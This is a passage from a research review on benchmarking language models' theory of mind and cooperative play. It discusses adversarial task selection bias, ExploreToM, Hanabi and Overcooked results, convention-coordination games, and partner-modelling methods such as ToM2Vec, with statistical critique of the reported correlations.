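Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on half of the candidate tasks and 20% of the time on the rest, for an overall success rate of 50%. If researchers run each task once and keep only the failures, they will keep about a fifth of the easier tasks and four fifths of the harder ones. The model's expected score on the remaining tasks is 32%, although its ability hasn't changed. A second model with the same overall success rate, but whose failures were unrelated to the first model's, would still score about 50%.

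Selecting questions because a model fails them can therefore distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language tests by removing questions that were easy for a chosen model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also depended on which one was used as the filter, and models did especially badly on questions filtered with the same underlying model.

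Human annotators also disagreed on a larger share of the remaining questions. Any filter that keeps the questions a model fails risks this, because a good model will fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of candidate questions have wrong keys and a model fails all of them, along with 20% of the others. If researchers keep only the failures, 21% of the remaining questions will have wrong keys. EnactToM should remove many such faulty tasks by running each one with all secrets revealed and keeping only those that are solved.

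In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026), Li measured how much models lose in score when they help choose the questions. The study used results from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and kept only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved. With eight models on the panel, a member scored on average about 4.1 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With 96 models, the penalty was 0.4 points. Li also proved that a model's vote can never raise its own score if the same answers are used to choose the questions and to score the models.

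Two of the models that supplied EnactToM's failed examples, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2, are also in the results table. This overlap may explain part of Gemini's lead of more than 20 points over GPT-5.4 on the standard split. It can't fully explain the ranking, because o3 and Kimi-K2.5 also did badly and supplied no examples. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the highest task score on the hard split, although the differences there are small.

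A low score on selected tasks also doesn't show how often a model would fail in an ordinary home. GPT-5 did much better on a different test of acting on beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave six models 600 tasks that required making another character believe something by moving objects and directing people. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the human participants.

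To measure how common the failures are, researchers could set aside, before any model attempts the tasks with private secrets, a random sample of those that pass every other check. Li recommends that benchmark creators name the models used to choose the questions, publish the selection rule and report those models' scores separately.

### ExploreToM's search for difficult stories

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had already combined program-checked answers with the selection of scenarios that models get wrong. Its system, ExploreToM, generates stories similar to the Sally-Anne task. A program tracks where everything is, what each character believes and what each character thinks the others believe. If Beth leaves the kitchen, the program records that everyone in the kitchen knows she has left and that everyone elsewhere still thinks she is there. It can then write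 questions and work out the answers without a language model.

Human judgments matched 99% of the answers in a sample of 100 questions. After a language model rewrote the stories to sound more natural, agreement in another sample was 89%.

To find difficult stories, the program adds three events at a time and tests the target model on each unfinished story. It then extends the stories with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and *h* is lower if the story is likely to end up with the features the researchers want, such as a certain number of characters. On the hardest groups of stories, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%.

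Sclar and colleagues also tested each model on stories that the program had selected to be difficult for the others.

| Stories selected against | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Each model did worst on the stories selected against it. GPT-4o was 11 points ahead of Llama on the stories selected against Llama, but only 1 point ahead on those selected against GPT-4o.

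The search also found failures that had little to do with theory of mind. About half the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model only had to keep track of events. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions where the choice of character mattered. EnactToM partly addresses this problem with a run in which all secrets are revealed, and its agents have to act rather than just answer questions. However, ExploreToM gives researchers much more certainty about the right answers.

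Crude rules can answer questions that are difficult for a language model. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that two rules that ignore what anyone believes would get 87% of ExploreToM's questions right. One rule answers questions about rooms with the only room in the story or the one it emphasises most. The other answers questions about containers with the container mentioned last.

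A model trained on such questions may learn the rules instead of theory of mind. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its score on similar questions rose from 62% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the training method. But its score on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, fell from 44% to about 35%. Sclar and colleagues had earlier trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ExploreToM, and its Hi-ToM score rose from 30% to 59%. The two teams used different models and training data, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

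Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, which gives the right answer to about 95% of its questions. High scores on it are therefore hard to interpret, including the 100% that GPT-5.4 achieved with a special reasoning method in *Mind the Perspective* (2026).

Test writers can easily look for shortcuts by trying a few simple rules on each new batch of scenarios. For EnactToM, one rule could be that every agent sends all its secrets to the first teammate it can reach, regardless of who needs them. If teams following this rule often succeeded, the tasks would depend more on communicating quickly than on understanding what each partner knows.

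## Whether test scores carry over to play with a partner

Questions about single moments in a game are a useful shortcut only if models that answer them well also play well. In a whole game, a model has to make dozens of choices in a row, deal with the results of its own mistakes and work with a partner who reacts to what it does.

### Whole games in 2024 and 2025

Agashe and colleagues tested models both on questions and in play with a partner. GPT-4-turbo chose the best next action in less than 40% of the CoordinationQA scenarios, but when it played Overcooked-AI with a copy of itself, it outscored two kinds of trained agent in three of the five layouts.

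| Layout | Agent trained with copies of itself | Agent trained in a population | GPT-4-turbo | Mixtral | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 167 | 190 | 260 | 200 | 47 |
| Forced Coordination | 152 | 170 | 180 | 47 | 67 |
| Counter Circuit | 122 | 140 | 160 | 100 | 53 |

At 20 points a soup, 260 points is 13 soups.

The contrast is probably partly due to the CoordinationQA scenarios being edge cases. Most moments in a kitchen game are routine, as the test with the partner hidden suggested. The language models also have an advantage in this comparison, because software carries out their choices, whereas the trained agents choose every step themselves.

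GPT-4-turbo did much worse in Hanabi than in Overcooked. It averaged 13.3 points out of 25, while trained agents score about 24 when playing with copies of themselves. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 1.3 and Mixtral 0.3. GPT-4-turbo's modest theory-of-mind score on CoordinationQA fits its Hanabi results better than its Overcooked results, because Hanabi players have to consider what their partner knows on almost every turn.

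Agashe and colleagues also paired GPT-4-turbo with unfamiliar Hanabi partners, OBL-1 and OBL-4, which are trained agents whose hints don't rely on private conventions. The Simplified Action Decoder is the self-taught agent described earlier.

| | With a copy | With OBL-1 | With OBL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 22.0 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

The trained agent's score roughly halved with OBL-1 as its partner and fell by three quarters with OBL-4, while GPT-4-turbo's barely changed. Each average comes from only three games, but the trained agent's drop is too large to be due to chance.

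GPT-4-turbo's steady score is harder to interpret. OBL agents are much better at Hanabi than GPT-4-turbo, so playing with them should have raised its score, which may have hidden some loss from playing with a stranger. OBL agents' hints are also designed to be easy to understand, so a partner with its own conventions would be a harder test.

In Overcooked-AI, GPT-4-turbo worked well with a program that imitated human players. It outscored an agent trained with such a program in nine of ten comparisons across five layouts and two starting positions. However, each of GPT-4-turbo's scores came from a single game, and three of its nine leads were worth less than one soup.

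### What the correlations can show

Agashe and colleagues compared question scores with full-game scores for four models, which is too few to establish a relationship. The usual test for a correlation *r* between *n* pairs of scores is:

*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With four models, *t* has to exceed 4.30 to reach the 5% level, which means the correlation *r* has to exceed about 0.95. A comparison of rankings can't reach the 5% level even if they agree perfectly. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly or be exact opposites one time in 12, or 8.3%.

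A single outlying model could also produce a correlation above 0.95. GPT-4-turbo was far ahead on the questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral could barely play Hanabi. When one point is far from a tight cluster, a straight line fits the data well whatever the pattern inside the cluster.

The same problem affects a second set of correlations, which don't involve full games. They measure whether models that score well on CoordinationQA's theory-of-mind or comprehension questions also score well on its planning questions.

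| Compared with planning | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Comprehension | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, so an unusually high score has a large influence. Spearman's uses only the models' ranks, so first place counts the same whether the lead is 1 point or 20. These invented scores show how one strong model can make the two coefficients differ.

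| Model | Theory of mind | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 22% |
| C | 24% | 14% |
| D | 28% | 6% |
| E | 32% | 18% |
| F | 54% | 39% |

Among models A to E, both correlations are exactly zero. Adding F, whose scores are like GPT-4-turbo's, raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.79 and Spearman's to 0.43. These are close to the reported 0.81 and 0.39, so the real data may have a similar pattern. In that case, the scores would show that GPT-4-turbo was better than the other models at everything, but not that models that predict a partner better also tend to plan better.

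A rank correlation of 0.39 would need about 26 models to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and one of 0.51 would need about 16. A study of whether question scores predict play would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7.

### Seventeen models playing Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of full games. It tested 17 models at Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally scored above 13 points, and the others scored below 10. With the most helpful prompt, the best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players.

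The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the current state of the game and what players had learned directly from hints. The second added a list of what each card could still be, along with strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. The third omitted the list and required the model to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

Adding the list and advice to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.9 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 4.1 and Grok-3's by 3.9. When models had to keep their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with the second prompt, Grok-3-mini 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 lower. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 points here with a simple prompt, compared with only 6 in another benchmark's two-player games.

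A model's Hanabi score changes with the prompt, so a question score can't predict a single Hanabi score for it. CoordinationQA lists what each card could be, so its Hanabi questions resemble games played with the second prompt. Scores on those questions are less likely to predict how well a model plays when it has to remember the hints itself.

The scores also aren't directly comparable with GPT-4-turbo's 13.3. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* notes that Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, whereas earlier work on Hanabi usually gives such teams zero. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.3 under the stricter rule, with separate steps for interpreting its partner and checking its move.

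#### Training on single moves

A training experiment in the same study is better evidence that judging single moments can help in whole games. Ramesh and colleagues had a language model rate the possible moves at individual points in recorded games. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,000 examples from o3's games, rewarding it according to the ratings.

With the second prompt, the small model's average score in whole games rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 points, and when it kept its own notes, the average rose from about 1.7 to 8.3. The untrained model rarely gave early hints about 1s, for example, but a version trained only to imitate stronger players learned to give them and play those cards. The model trained on ratings also raised its success rate from about 61% to 72% in a different cooperative game, in which ten agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden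 target.

This shows that better choices at single moments can produce better games. But the training examples came from whole games and included routine turns, so the result doesn't show that 66 hand-picked scenarios would identify the better player. The model may also have improved partly by learning the required format.

### Agreeing with a stranger

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* uses very small games to find out why teams fail. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob guess correctly for a total of 5. Either player can instead stop the game for a point or less.

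The light is useful only if both players agree on what it means, and they can't discuss this beforehand. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will interpret it as she intends with probability *p* and otherwise guess wrong. Using the light is then worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10 points. This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 75%. With no reason to prefer one meaning, *p* is about 50%, so Alice should remove the wall.

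In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and recognised that neither meaning was inherently preferable. It used the light anyway, with "on" meaning "cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant "dog". Each found a reason for its own choice without considering that its partner might reason differently.

Newer models often make the same mistake. The researchers had three of them play Alice many times at different levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

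| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how often it removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time, far more often than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did so more than 95% of the time. These three are the newest models in any of the full-game or small-game studies covered here. The results don't show how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 would do.

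GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

The researchers don't attribute all these failures to weak theory of mind. A model may understand that partners can interpret a signal differently but fail to notice that this game has no agreed signal. When the researchers added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each scored exactly 5 in every game with a copy of itself, so they could choose the safe action once the prompt drew attention to the problem.

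The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version where players could work out a shared meaning as they played. Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 95.8 points to 50.0, and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50.0, because both models chose the safe option in every round.

#### From small games to Hanabi

The researchers also ran a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Most failures came from players assuming different conventions. For example, one player would assume that every card in a hint was playable when the player who gave the hint hadn't meant that. The same problem had appeared in the earlier, smaller game, but the instruction that fixed it there didn't improve Hanabi scores, so success on a small test doesn't guarantee success in a longer game.

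Scores from games with a copy of the same player can also be misleading. In another experiment, five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote a program that could play both Alice and Bob. The programs averaged 9.75 points, an almost perfect score, when they played both parts, but −0.51 when paired with another model's program.

Mixed teams did better in the study by Ramesh and colleagues. When the models kept their own notes, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and players have many chances to recover from a misunderstanding in a full Hanabi game, whereas a single misunderstanding decides the result of the cat-and-dog game.

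### Wasted effort behind a good result

A team can finish its task without its members working well together. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) separates two cooks and gives them different actions, so they have to communicate and exchange ingredients to finish a dish. *Beyond Task Success* extends it with kitchens where either cook could do the whole job alone. There, cooperation is only a way to save time, and a good partner has to judge when help is worth the effort.

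According to its abstract, teams from three families of models often completed their tasks but wasted effort. They repeated work, responded late to requests or ignored them, and made moves that the software had to correct. Results also depended strongly on which model had which role. Prompting the models to reason about their partners improved some of these measures but didn't reliably solve the problems.

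Whether question scores appear to predict play depends partly on how researchers measure play. Suppose two teams both finish a dish, one in 30 moves and the other in 60. If researchers record only success, the teams look equal, and a question test that correctly ranked the first team higher would seem to have no predictive value. Measuring time and repeated work would reveal the difference.

*When Plans Collide* describes the opposite problem in pairs of agents that negotiated over how to divide shared resources between their own projects. Each agent could find the best solution alone, but pairs consistently failed to reach it. They shared too little information and stayed close to early proposals made without it. Even when they agreed on a plan, they sometimes didn't carry it out. Asking a model for the best joint plan would not have tested whether it shares information, revises early proposals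 or keeps to an agreement.

### Adding a model of the partner

Two 2026 studies tested whether agents play better when given a representation of what their partner is doing. They also tested agents without one, so the results show how much ordinary models lose by predicting their partners poorly or failing to use their predictions.

*ToM2Vec* trains a model to anticipate its partner's reasoning. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together. The method takes ten vectors (lists of numbers) from one copy's internal activity as it reasons, and trains the other copy to produce similar vectors using only its own view of the game. The training does not reward the model for a high score. In later games, the trained model produces ten such vectors before it reasons about its own move.

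The researchers measured each agent version's Overcooked score and how often it correctly predicted its partner's next action from six options. Readers can therefore compare prediction with play across seven methods that use the same model.

| Method | Next action predicted correctly | Average Overcooked score |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 55.3% | 94.7 |
| Prompt to think about the partner | 56.3% | 96.4 |
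| Majority choice from three attempts | 57.7% | 98.7 |
| Prompt to take the partner's perspective | 58.0% | 96.7 |
| Estimating the partner's depth of reasoning | 60.0% | 98.9 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 61.3% | 97.6 |
| ToM2Vec | 64.0% | 106.7 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.86, or 0.82 by rank. This is better evidence of a link than the four-model comparison, and the questions were about moments sampled from the same game. But the correlation depends partly on ToM2Vec, which was best on both measures. Without ToM2Vec, it falls to 0.70, below the 0.81 needed for significance at the 5% level with six methods. All seven methods also use the same small model, so the result may not apply to comparisons between different models.

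When the researchers gave the untrained Qwen3-8B its partner's actual intention and next action, its average score rose by 23.0 points, to 117.7. Prompting it to think about its partner added only 1.7 points. The model could therefore make good use of accurate information about its partner, but prompting it to think produced little of that information. ToM2Vec gained 12.0 points, about half the gain from the true information.

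The partner mattered even more. In Asymmetric Advantages, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 93 with a copy of itself, 90 with Gemma-4 and 193 with GPT-5.4. ToM2Vec raised the score with GPT-5.4 to 214, although it had never trained with that model. A full-game score therefore partly measures the partner, so researchers comparing models should give them all the same partners.

#### Knowing that the partner has changed plans

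*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that understand a change in their partner's behaviour but carry on with an old plan. A language model chooses a job, such as washing plates, and software carries out the steps. The system keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing and updates these probabilities after each move it observes.

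Suppose Alice is 90% sure that Bob is fetching an onion, and the only alternative is a plate. He then steps towards the plates, a move with a probability of 10% if he wants an onion and 70% if he wants a plate. The odds that he wants an onion fall from 9:1 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%. After two more such steps, the probability is below 3%. If Bob's moves are unlikely enough under a stable and confident estimate of his goal, the system interrupts Alice's current job and prompts the language model for a new plan.

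The researchers compared this system with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't interrupt its plans in this way. The agents played a more complex version of Overcooked with partners that strongly preferred particular jobs. The table shows how often each agent correctly identified its partner's job, and how often it still did something unhelpful after doing so.

| Layout | Correct, with interruptions | Correct, ProAgent | Unhelpful, with interruptions | Unhelpful, ProAgent |
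|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
| Forced Coordination | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

The agent with interruptions and ProAgent were equally good at predicting what their partner was doing, so a test of prediction alone would have scored them the same. In the Open layout with partners who preferred plating and washing, however, the agent with interruptions averaged 1,533 points and ProAgent averaged 732. Nearly all of this difference came from how the agents used their predictions, whereas in the ToM2Vec comparison better predictions went with better play.

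In the same setting, Goel and colleagues removed parts of their system. With neither the partner estimate in the prompt nor interruptions, the agent averaged 1,080 points. Adding the estimate to the prompt raised the average to 1,190, and using the estimate only to trigger interruptions raised it to 1,405. But in the Ring layout with partners who preferred fetching ingredients, the agent with neither averaged 607 points, with enormous variation, while the full system averaged 506.

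These experiments used the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the newer one wasn't consistently better. Agents trained for such games outscored the best language-model agent in seven of the nine combinations of layout and partner type. So the 2024 result, in which GPT-4-turbo usually outscored a trained agent when each played with a human stand-in, doesn't extend to newer trained agents and partners with stronger habits.
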